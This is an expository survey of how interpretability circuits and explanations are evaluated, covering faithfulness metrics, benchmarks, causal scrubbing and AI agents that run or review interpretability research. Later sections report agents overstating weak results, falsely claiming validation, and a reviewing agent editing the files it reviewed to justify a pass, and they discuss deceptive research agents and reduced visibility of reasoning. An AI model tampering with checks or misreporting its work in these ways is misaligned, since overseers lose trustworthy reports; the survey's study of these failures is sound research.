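The 87% faithfulness that Wang and colleagues reported for the indirect-object circuit depends on how they measured it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders tested the same circuit in other ways in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024). The score rose when they ablated individual edges instead of whole heads, to a median well over 100% in one version. It fell when they replaced the ablated activations with ones from another prompt instead of averages, and when they ablated at every token position.

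Even the order of the arithmetic matters. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 0.3, dividing the averages gives

$$\frac{(3.0+0.3)/2}{(4.0+0.1)/2}\approx 80\%.$$

The average of the two ratios, 75% and 300%, is 187.5%. On real prompts, Miller and colleagues found individual scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher traced most of these extreme scores to prompts where the model rates the two answers almost equally, so calculating the score means dividing by a number close to zero. An extreme score on one prompt is therefore weak evidence against a circuit, but an average can still hide prompts where the circuit behaves quite differently from the model.

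One check on a circuit is whether the search finds it again with a different random seed. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a method for image models that keeps a component only if it is selected often enough across 1,000 randomly thinned datasets, and leaves borderline components undecided. Over 40 seeds, the average overlap was 0.973. This suggests that the result depends little on the seed, but it doesn't show that the circuit is correct, because the method could make the same mistake on every run.

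Another test is whether a model trained from a different seed has the same circuit. Across the ten training runs of Pythia-160m, the minimal sets ranged from one to five heads, which suggests that it often does not. Each circuit can still be correct for its own run, but it is weak evidence about the circuits in other runs.

### Models with a known circuit

To find out whether a test or search method works, researchers need a model whose circuit they already know. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer without training, so the program determines what each component does. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that the resulting models look unnatural, with most weights and activations at zero and no superposition.

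Even a compiled model can have different correct circuits for different purposes. Miller and colleagues examined a Tracr model that calculates the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit must include the edge. If the edge's value is instead replaced with its value from another prompt, nothing changes, and the circuit can leave the edge out.

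This explains ACDC's poor score on the compiled model for reversing a list. ACDC had replaced activations with those from other prompts, while the reference circuit contained the edges needed under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used a reference circuit that matched the ablation method, ACDC and two other methods all recovered it perfectly. Similarly, an indirect-object circuit found with mean ablation can leave out whatever makes the model predict a name, because every prompt calls for one.

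InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers with more natural weights. For 85 of them, Gupta and colleagues started from a Tracr program. The last uses a simplified indirect-object circuit. They trained each model as follows:

1. Assign each part of the known circuit to a component of a new transformer.
2. Patch a part of the known circuit and the matching component with values from another input, and penalise the new transformer if the two outputs differ.
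3. Patch a component that has no assigned part, and penalise any change in the output.
4. Also train the transformer to give the right answers without patching.

Models trained without the third step gave the right answers, but components outside the intended circuit still affected the output. In models trained with it, those components had almost no effect when the team replaced their outputs with values from other inputs or with averages. Some still had an effect when the team set their outputs to zero (zero ablation), so the known circuits may not be exact in every sense.

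On 16 of the InterpBench models, ACDC identified the true edges better than subnetwork probing and plain edge attribution patching, and about as well as EAP-IG. A method that fails on InterpBench is unlikely to be reliable on a large language model. But each InterpBench model does only one small task, so success there is weak evidence that a method will work on a model that does thousands of things at once.

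### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits, so it matters whether the better circuit gets the higher score. Geng and colleagues tested this on four tasks with published circuits and ten InterpBench models. They ran four search methods 30 times on each of these 14 cases, which gave 1,680 circuits, and compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by the same method.

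They measured faithfulness by KL divergence on 100 prompts. They counted one circuit as better than another if it gave the model's own answer (or a valid year, in the Greater-Than task) more often on 100 held-out prompts. The table shows how often faithfulness mistakenly ranked the worse circuit higher on the four language tasks. For the mistakes in the first column of results, the last column gives the average gap between the two circuits in how often they gave such answers on the held-out prompts.

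| Search method | Activations from other prompts | Mean ablation | Zero ablation | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.82 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.10 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.87 points |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 1.96 points |

Faithfulness is informative, because choosing by it picked the worse circuit less often than a coin toss would, which is about half the time. The mistakes in the first column were also minor, since the two circuits typically differed on one or two prompts in a hundred. The held-out test always used activations from other prompts, which puts the other two ablations at a disadvantage. A circuit that gives the model's answer more often may still use a different mechanism from the model's.

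Faithfulness scores can favor a much worse circuit. Geng and colleagues compared the known circuit in one InterpBench model with edited versions of the same size. Under zero ablation, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 72% of comparisons. In those cases, it matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the better circuit.

Geng and colleagues blame the ablation, because replacing the signals that a circuit's components normally receive from the rest of the model changes how those components behave. To test this, they took 100 pairs with a persistent wrong ranking and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits, which corrected the ranking in 96 cases. They allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, which makes success easier, but each correction had to hold on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals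 was enough.

### Causal scrubbing

The tests so far mostly check which components belong in a circuit. Causal scrubbing checks a written explanation of what those components do. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced it in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. A hypothesis about a model implies that certain activations are interchangeable, so the researcher interchanges them and checks whether the behaviour survives:

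1. Write down what each important component computes and which earlier components it uses.
2. For each component, choose another input on which the hypothesis gives the same value, and use the activation from that input.
3. Do the same for everything that feeds into the component, choosing inputs separately for each path.
4. Replace whatever the hypothesis calls irrelevant with activations from random inputs.
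5. Measure how much of the model's performance is left.

A common score is the share of the loss recovered,

$$\frac{L_{\text{random}}-L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}}-L_{\text{model}}},$$

where $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss when all the activations are scrambled.

One could test the claim that the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small signal only the position where the repeated name first appeared by replacing their outputs with those from a sentence that has other names in the same order. If the claim is true, the swap should not reduce the logit difference. Wang and colleagues' formula attributes 2.31 of the logit difference to position and 0.99 to the name itself. If the unrelated names contribute nothing, the swap would leave about 2.31 out of 3.30, or 70%, and the claim would fail even though it identifies the right heads.

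Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* series used the method to refine an account of how a small language model continues repeated sequences. The number of paths is a serious obstacle in larger models. In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, a path can go through any one head in each layer or skip the layer, which gives 13¹², or about 23 trillion, paths before counting MLPs. Passing the test is also weaker evidence for a hypothesis than failing is against it. A hypothesis that every detail of every activation matters would pass automatically, because it allows no swaps.

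### What to ask of a published circuit

Few published circuits would pass every one of these tests, and some failures are worse than others. These questions help to separate a wrong circuit from one that is only narrower than its description:

- **What is left when the researchers ablate the circuit?** If the behaviour mostly survives, the model has another way to produce it. The circuit may still be real, but it is not the whole explanation.
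- **Does it beat random circuits of the same size?** If not, there is little reason to believe it. If it beats random circuits but not those for unrelated tasks, it probably consists of general machinery.
- **Which prompts and wordings does it cover?** A circuit tested on one sentence template explains that template until someone tries others.
- **Which edges come back when the researchers repeat the search?** A stable core can be informative even if the outer edges change with the sample, ablation or attribution method.
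- **How does it do on individual prompts, including the model's mistakes?** A good average can hide a circuit that misses most of the model's errors, as the indirect-object circuit does.
- **Has the explanation predicted anything new?** A wrong explanation can fit the prompts that produced it, but it is less likely to predict the model's errors on new ones, as the indirect-object explanation did for sentences that repeat both names.

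## Giving interpretability experiments to AI agents

Explaining a circuit involves labelling its units, proposing what they do together, running interventions, and writing up and reviewing the result. Search algorithms and trained agents like Khadka's only help choose the components. For the other work, researchers increasingly use AI agents, which are language models that write and run code over many steps. Labels are the easiest part to check, because a program can test them on new text. A wrong claim about a mechanism is harder to catch, because the experiment offered as evidence may not test it.

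### Describing neurons in bulk

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For each neuron, they followed these steps:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and pick the 20 that activate the neuron most.
2. Show GPT-4 these texts with the neuron's activation on each token, and ask for a short description.
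3. Give only the description to another copy of GPT-4, which predicts the neuron's activation on each token of a test text.
4. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Suppose the real activations on four tokens are 0, 8, 0 and 2. A description scores 0.97 if it leads to predictions of 0, 10, 0 and 0, while a vaguer one scores 0.46 if it leads to predictions of 5, 5, 0 and 0.

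This simulation score measures how well a description predicts when a neuron fires, which says nothing about what the neuron does to the output. A stricter version overwrites the neuron's activations with the predicted ones:

$$\text{ablation score}=1-\frac{D_{\text{predicted}}}{D_{\text{mean}}}.$$

Here $D$ is the average change in the model's output when the neuron's activations are replaced with either the predicted activations or the neuron's mean. A perfect description scores 1, and one no better than the mean scores 0. Atkinson and Feucht explain in *Automated Interpretability* (2024) that this test took too much compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on correlation. Goodfire later used a similar replacement test on its agent-written descriptions of Qwen neurons.

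The first results were poor. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons were not very interesting. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident. The neurons may have been part of the problem. When Bills and colleagues searched one layer for directions that were easy to describe, the average score rose from 0.147 to 0.718, although they had optimised the directions for that score.

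By October 2024, the method worked much better. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained one model to write descriptions and another to predict activations, generated 25 candidates for each neuron, and kept the best. This cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's.

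The comparison slightly favours the machine, which had 25 attempts per neuron while the expert averaged three. The scoring model had also been trained on descriptions like the ones it was scoring. With a scoring model that had no such training, the machine's lead was smaller, with an average of 0.38 to the expert's 0.34. A more important limit is that the descriptions mainly cover each neuron's strongest activations. Choi and colleagues saw cases where the neurons that mattered for an answer were active at lower levels, which the descriptions may not cover.

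Labelling is now cheap enough to do routinely. EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 with Llama 3.1 would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Vague labels are still common, and *NeuronScope* (2026) attributes them to forcing a single description on neurons that do several things.

### Agents that choose their own experiments

The labelling loop runs the same steps on every neuron. MAIA, which Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets a language model choose what to try next. The language model has tools for finding the pictures that most activate a neuron in an image model, generating new pictures and editing existing ones. To test whether a neuron detects dogs, for example, it can replace the dog in a picture with a cat and check whether the activation falls.

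Atkinson and Feucht report that, in a test on artificial neurons with known functions, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of an older single-step method and slightly preferred them to descriptions written by people. These experiments change the input image and measure the neuron's response, so they can show what triggers the neuron but not what it does to the rest of the network.

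Later systems kept the design but made the interface less restrictive. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) lets its agent write free-form code and reuse results from earlier experiments. *AnyBottle* (2026) still uses a MAIA agent to name visual concepts, and makes it conclude after 25 rounds.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to study language-model circuits. They gave it 20 prompts and the components of a published circuit, and it studied each component in rounds. In each round it read the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It could patch activations, inspect attention patterns and use the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at a middle layer into token scores as if that layer were the last.

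The agent's explanations often matched those that human researchers had published for six circuits. But Claude did about as well when it simply received a fixed set of results and answered in one go. That could mean that designing experiments adds little. Haklay and colleagues put much of the blame on the test:

- A judge model matched each explanation to one of the published descriptions. Each circuit had only two to seven, so a vague explanation or an educated guess could easily be right.
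- Claude could list the heads in the indirect-object circuit and their roles from memory. It never mentioned recognising the task while it was analysing it.
- The published answer could be wrong. In Pythia-160M, the previous token received the most attention from a supposed previous-token head in only 42% of 150 ordinary texts.

To test how much Claude relied on memory, researchers mixed shuffled numbers into its experimental results for the indirect-object task. Claude's accuracy fell sharply once more than 70% of the numbers were shuffled, so it was using the evidence. With less shuffling, its accuracy barely fell, either because Claude could still make out the pattern or because it already knew the answer.

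They also propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. On a scale from −1 to 1, the human grouping of heads in the indirect-object circuit scored 0.21, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03, and random groupings averaged −0.28. The test makes memorised explanations less useful, but it checks only which heads belong together, so an agent could group them correctly and still describe every group wrongly.

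### Tests on circuits with known answers

A better way to avoid memorised answers is to use circuits that nobody has written about. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses 84 of the small InterpBench transformers, whose circuits are known from the programs used to train them. Its agent, HyVE, receives a circuit and examples of the model's inputs and outputs. For each component, it makes observations, proposes a hypothesis and tests it with an intervention. It gets up to three tries, then describes the component and the whole task.

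Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models. Each component belonged to one of five types, such as "aggregator". Two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also compared the written descriptions with the known answers, and the lower of their two scores counted.

| Model running HyVE | Component type correct | Component description (0 to 1) | Task correct | Code ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
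| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The agents clearly learned something, since always answering with the most common type would be right only 44% of the time. But the circuits are tiny, averaging 1.94 components, and the descriptions of individual components were still often wrong or incomplete.

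In a sample of 17 components, the hypotheses from the three stronger models nearly always followed from what the agent had observed. The tests were weaker. For example, one agent studying a model that flags spam words proposed that an MLP layer combined information from earlier tokens. It planned to patch the layer at the spam words and ablate one neuron. This could show that the layer mattered for detecting spam, but not that it combined information from earlier tokens.

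Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, using the same Claude model as HyVE but without HyVE's fixed steps. The agent ran a causal intervention in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observations alone, and in the other 4 it guessed the task from the examples without loading the model. Yet it identified the task in about 77% of cases, as often as HyVE did, so a benchmark that scores only the answer cannot distinguish a tested explanation from a good guess.

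One response is to make the intervention compulsory, as HyVE does. Removing that step lowered the share of tasks that all four models got right, by 14 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Claude. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* also tests labels causally, scoring features partly by the effects of changing them. A compulsory intervention doesn't guarantee a relevant experiment, as the spam example shows, so someone has to check that the planned experiment could prove the hypothesis wrong.

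Success on small circuits is also a poor guide to success on real ones. In a trial on Llama 3 8B, the agents tried to explain ten components that researchers had linked to adding three numbers. Claude got eight right and two partly right, and GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong. It often mistook a signal that correlated with the answer for a cause of it. Ten components are too few to rank the models, and all of them have successors, but the change in order is a reason not to rely on benchmark scores alone.

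### Reviewing agent-run research

In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (November 2025), Tan argued that agents could already run these experiments and that the bottleneck had become reviewing and trusting their work. GPT-5.4's failure rate suggests that some models still had trouble running the code months later. Tan also describes a failure that is harder to see than a crash, in which an agent claimed to have validated a circuit when its code had only checked whether each component was on the agent's own list.

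Tan, Xiaoyan Bai, Ari Holtzman and others built a reviewing agent called MechEvalAgent. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tested it on 30 projects, 20 by an AI agent and 10 human-written repositories. MechEvalAgent runs on Claude Code and examines the plan, code and data as well as the report. For coherence, it checks whether the code follows the plan and the results support the conclusions. For reproducibility, one agent repeats the experiments without seeing the report, and another compares the results. For generalisability, it tries the findings on a new model, new data or a related task.

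More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. Many failures were ordinary bugs or missing packages. Others undermined the conclusion:

- An agent that repeated the indirect-object study reported that its results "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Its circuit had kept −4.2% of the model's performance.
- An agent studying acronyms calculated its main correlation on the first 20 examples without saying so. It reported 0.66, and the full dataset gave 0.72.
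- An agent studying unanswerable questions called its circuit important, though ablating it had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components.
- A human-written repository had no code for two experiments that the paper reported.

MechEvalAgent agreed with human experts on more than 80% of checks, but versions that could not run code agreed on only about 45%. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures that the experts found, and another 51 that they had missed. It usually took an hour or less per project, while the experts took 2.2 hours on average.

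The figure of 51 probably overstates the agent's performance. The agent reviewed each project three times, and a failure in any run counted, whereas a single expert reviewed each project once. Some of the extra failures were disagreements over what a check meant, such as whether repeated code counts as redundant. The experts, who had co-written the paper, rated the agent's findings above 4.7 out of 5, but they also caught problems it had missed. In one project, a reported effect of +0.13 for a neuron came from a translation task alone, not from the average over all tasks.

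Rerunning the code is a good way to catch selective reporting when the evidence is in the repository, but it would not reveal ten failed experiments that an agent deleted before reporting the eleventh. Bai and colleagues therefore ask for the agent's plan and working records along with its report, and Khan and colleagues want failed and incomplete tests to stay visible to human reviewers.

### When the research agent may be misaligned

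The stakes are higher when the research is about misalignment. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, says that Anthropic's interpretability team has put significant effort into finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, including cyber exploits and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to select neurons, and compared neurons in finetuned models with the same neurons before finetuning. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that the finetuning had added. Since a similarity search could also select the neurons, the result is better evidence that the neurons are useful than that the agent is.

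An agent in such an investigation could have the same fault it is looking for, or a reason to hide it. The risk is smaller when success is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents develop training methods to reduce ten problems such as deception. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers on public benchmarks. Chen and colleagues cite an argument that automated researchers are more dangerous where flawed human judgment lets their errors pass. Explaining a circuit relies partly on human judgment, because the logit difference can be measured but someone has to decide whether the experiment tests the explanation.

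Reviewing agents can misbehave too. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was reviewing to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade it. Bai and colleagues attribute such behaviour to optimism in ambiguous cases and poor instruction-following. There is no sign of a hidden goal. The team restricted the agent's file access and tracked every change, which would also make deliberate tampering harder.

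Researchers have several other defences, but each has limits. People can rerun an agent's key interventions, since a patch gives the same result whoever proposed it, but this helps less if the agent also chose the prompts and the metric. A model from another company can act as a second reviewer, as in the scoring of HyVE, but two models can share a weakness. GPT-5, the judge in Haklay and colleagues' study, had also memorised the indirect-object circuit. People can also read an agent's written reasoning, but this may become less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

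Tan admitted in 2025 that the team did not know how to evaluate its evaluator. The later comparison with human experts partly addresses this problem, but it covered honest mistakes rather than sabotage. A more direct test would be to plant errors in finished research and count how many the reviewing agent reports. The planted errors would have to be as subtle as those a capable, deceptive model might make.

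## Measuring how much of a model has been explained

Language models can now label every neuron in a model for a few cents each, but even a full set of labels can leave most of the model's behaviour unexplained. Claims about how much of a model researchers understand usually rest on one of three numbers:

- the share of units, such as neurons or features, that have a label
- the share of behaviours that have a circuit
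- the share of performance that survives when researchers replace the model with their explanation of it

Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job is a measure of the first kind. It could be correct even if scores on the other two measures were very low.

### How 95% labelled can mean 30% explained

Suppose a small language model has 1,000 neurons, and researchers have written labels for 950 of them. To test the labels, they overwrite each labelled neuron's activations with the values that another model predicts from the label alone. They then set the other 50 neurons to their averages, because the explanation doesn't cover them. These made-up losses show what could happen:

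| What the researchers run | Loss |
|---|---|
| The original model | 2.0 |
| Labelled neurons predicted from their labels, the other 50 unchanged | 2.9 |
| Labelled neurons predicted from their labels, the other 50 at their averages | 4.1 |
| All 1,000 neurons at their averages | 5.0 |

The share of performance recovered is

$$\frac{5.0-4.1}{5.0-2.0}=0.3.$$

Imprecise labels account for 0.9 of the 2.1 rise in loss. From a label such as "Colorado", we can predict roughly when a neuron fires, but not how strongly. The 50 unlabelled neurons account for the other 1.2, which is more than half of the rise, although they make up only a twentieth of the neurons.

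The share of behaviours with a circuit has a different weakness. Nobody has a list of everything a language model does. A team with circuits for 19 of 20 tasks could also report 95%, but it probably chose those 20 tasks because they were easy to study.

The share of performance kept is the strictest of the three measures, but it depends heavily on the baseline. If the researchers had set every neuron to zero instead of to its average, the worst loss might have been 12.0, and the same explanation would have scored (12.0 − 4.1)/(12.0 − 2.0) = 79%.

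### Converting lost performance into training compute

Inserting OpenAI's autoencoder into GPT-4 reduced the model's performance to that of one trained with about 10% of the compute. The result looks much better when the baseline is GPT-4 with the residual stream at that layer set to zero. Against that baseline, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reported that GPT-4 kept 98.2% of its performance with the autoencoder in place.

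Both figures can be right because loss falls very slowly as training compute grows. A simplified version of the relationship is

$$L=kC^{-0.05},$$

where $L$ is the loss, $C$ is the compute and $k$ is a constant. The exponent is close to one that OpenAI researchers measured in 2020. A model with a tenth of the compute then has a loss only $10^{0.05}=1.12$ times as high. Conversely, a 5% rise in loss takes a model back to $1.05^{-20}=0.38$ of its compute, a cut of 62%. The real cut may be larger, because some of the loss comes from text that no model could predict. Training can only reduce the rest, so a 5% rise in the total is a bigger rise in the part that compute affects.

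The 10% figure covers one autoencoder at one layer of GPT-4, which is now an old model, so it doesn't show what current methods would achieve. The conversion is also limited because a large model with a faulty part isn't the same as a smaller model with the same loss. The large model might lose a rare ability that hardly affects its average loss.

### A network that adds with trigonometry

The best-known nearly complete explanation of a model is of a one-layer transformer that does modular addition, published by Neel Nanda and colleagues in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 112 and outputs the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 37.

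Nanda and colleagues found that the network treats numbers as angles on a circle, so that adding numbers means adding angles. It works at five frequencies $w_k=2\pi k/113$, each with its own whole number $k$:

1. The embedding turns $a$ and $b$ into the sines and cosines of $w_ka$ and $w_kb$.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine them, using identities such as
$$\cos(w_k(a+b))=\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)-\sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb).$$
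3. For every possible answer $c$, the output layer computes a weighted sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over the five frequencies.

At the right answer, every cosine equals 1, so the sum reaches its maximum. One frequency would be enough in principle, but some wrong answer would always score 0.998. With several frequencies, a wrong answer that scores close to 1 at one frequency usually scores much lower at another, so the right answer's sum is clearly the largest.

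The team worked out this algorithm from the weights and activations, then tested it. Simple trigonometric formulas closely matched the activations of 433 of the 512 MLP neurons. Replacing those activations with the formulas raised the loss by only 3% and didn't change accuracy. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output substantially worsened performance. Keeping only those frequencies lowered the loss by about 70%.

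That last result is strong evidence that the five frequencies are responsible for the network's good performance. But the algorithm doesn't explain the rest of the output, which made the network slightly worse, so it is an imperfect account of the network even though it outperforms it.

The 2023 explanation also didn't show how MLP neurons, which can't multiply directly, produce the products in the second step. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues worked this out for a related network in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024). Each neuron contributes roughly the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and the layer adds these areas to approximate an integral that gives the required trigonometric function.

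### Explanations that shorten a proof

A proof can test an explanation more strictly than an ablation can, because it has to cover every input. Jason Gross and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small transformers, with one attention head and no MLP, to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. They then wrote computer-assisted proofs of a lower bound on a network's accuracy.

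The simplest proof is to run the network on all $64^4=16{,}777{,}216$ inputs. This gives the exact accuracy, about 99.9% on average, and requires no understanding of the network. But each additional number in the input makes the proof 64 times longer.

Knowing the mechanism allows a shorter proof. The head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output, so there is no need to check every combination of smaller numbers. It is enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last in the sequence, and one more that represents the worst case for the rest. That leaves roughly $64^3=262{,}144$ combinations. This proof guaranteed an accuracy of about 95%. Even shorter proofs, which summarised the head's attention scores mainly by a single direction representing size, guaranteed roughly 80% at best.

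The guarantee weakens because a proof has to allow for the worst case in anything it leaves unexplained. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points and the explanation leaves out ten small effects, each worth up to 0.6. In practice they mostly cancel, but together they could cut the lead by 6 points, so the proof can't guarantee the answer. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of small errors as a key obstacle. More faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees, so the length of a proof and the strength of its guarantee together measure understanding. But a network with many layers has far more places for such errors to build up.

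### Transformers with almost no connections

Another way to get closer to a complete explanation is to train a model that is easier to explain. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

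They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did the task well when every other node was fixed at its average over the training text. At the same task loss, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit from the model severely damaged performance.

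The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative activation for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and tests whether the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and the full model did make mistakes on such lists when they were nested. Similarly capable dense models made the same mistakes. Correctly predicting new errors is better evidence for an explanation than a good ablation score.

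These models are far from fully explained. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took roughly a researcher-day each. The quotation-mark circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 connections, and parts omitted from the description have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without knowing the task in advance.

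A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of similar ability, and the researchers haven't managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce a competitive model. Instead, they have begun training sparse models alongside dense ones, with learned bridges that translate between the two sets of activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect.

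Outside researchers followed up in 2026. In April, Lin and colleagues released a tool for browsing one of the sparse models, warning that they hadn't fully validated it. They also described Weightpedia, a project in which researchers examine randomly chosen nonzero weights one at a time. They set a weight to zero, look for texts where this changes the output, and aim to write a short program that predicts when the weight matters. In July, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reported that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights passed its tests, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

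The paper counts zeros as trivially interpretable, which is reasonable but can produce misleading percentages. If 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, 99.9% of the weights count as explained before anyone has examined a connection.

The circuits also do not pass the strictest available tests. Gao and colleagues say that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao writes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest measures researchers can devise.

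### Predicting average behaviour without running the model

*Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposes another way to judge an explanation, by how well it predicts a network's average output without running the network on sample inputs. ARC is a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI alignment.

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. A "mechanistic" estimate is instead calculated from the network's structure. For example, if a ReLU neuron's input is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, calculus gives its average output as $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.40$. An average over 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06.

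ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, holds that a suitable explanation always allows a mechanistic estimate to do at least as well as sampling. For a network $M$, an estimate $G$ and the computing time of $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs, the basic requirement is

$$(G-\mathbb E[M(x)])^2\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}[M(x)].$$

The right-hand side is the average squared error of sampling. The explanation can't be much longer than the network's list of parameters, but it could still just contain the answer. The full version therefore requires estimating the average in randomly chosen contexts, using the same explanation for all of them.

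"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) gives the usual rule, which is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred tested inputs and nothing in its known structure explains why, a mechanistic estimator can count those results but can't extend the pattern to other inputs.

ARC's explanations only have to be usable by an algorithm, so they could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. A perfect score would therefore not provide the explanation most interpretability researchers want, one that people can use.

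In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* showed how hard the standard is to meet even for tiny networks. Its main examples are networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest has 10 parameters and handles lists of two numbers. From its weights, the researchers calculated that it should fail on about one in 13,000 lists, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate about as accurately by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

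They also use a stricter test called surprise accounting. It adds up how many bits of coincidence the explanation requires checking in the weights and how surprising the network's performance remains afterwards. For a full explanation, the total shouldn't exceed the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network. Here, the signs and sizes of the weights accounted for 14 bits, four comparisons for 4, and two near-equalities for about 22. The total of about 40 bits plausibly meets the test.

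The largest network in the collection that the researchers more or less understand has 32 parameters. They also put substantial effort into one with 432 parameters and 16 neurons, which is right 95.3% of the time on lists of ten. They worked out what five of its neurons do, including one that tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest. They used the idea to design a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in their design, or estimate the trained network's accuracy as well as sampling does.

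ARC has had more success with untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied MLPs with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They estimate the average output over a distribution of inputs by calculating how each layer changes the distribution's averages, correlations and departures from a normal distribution. At a fixed depth and for a small enough error $\varepsilon$, the computing time grows as $n/\varepsilon^2$ for a network of width $n$, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations as sampling to reach the same error.

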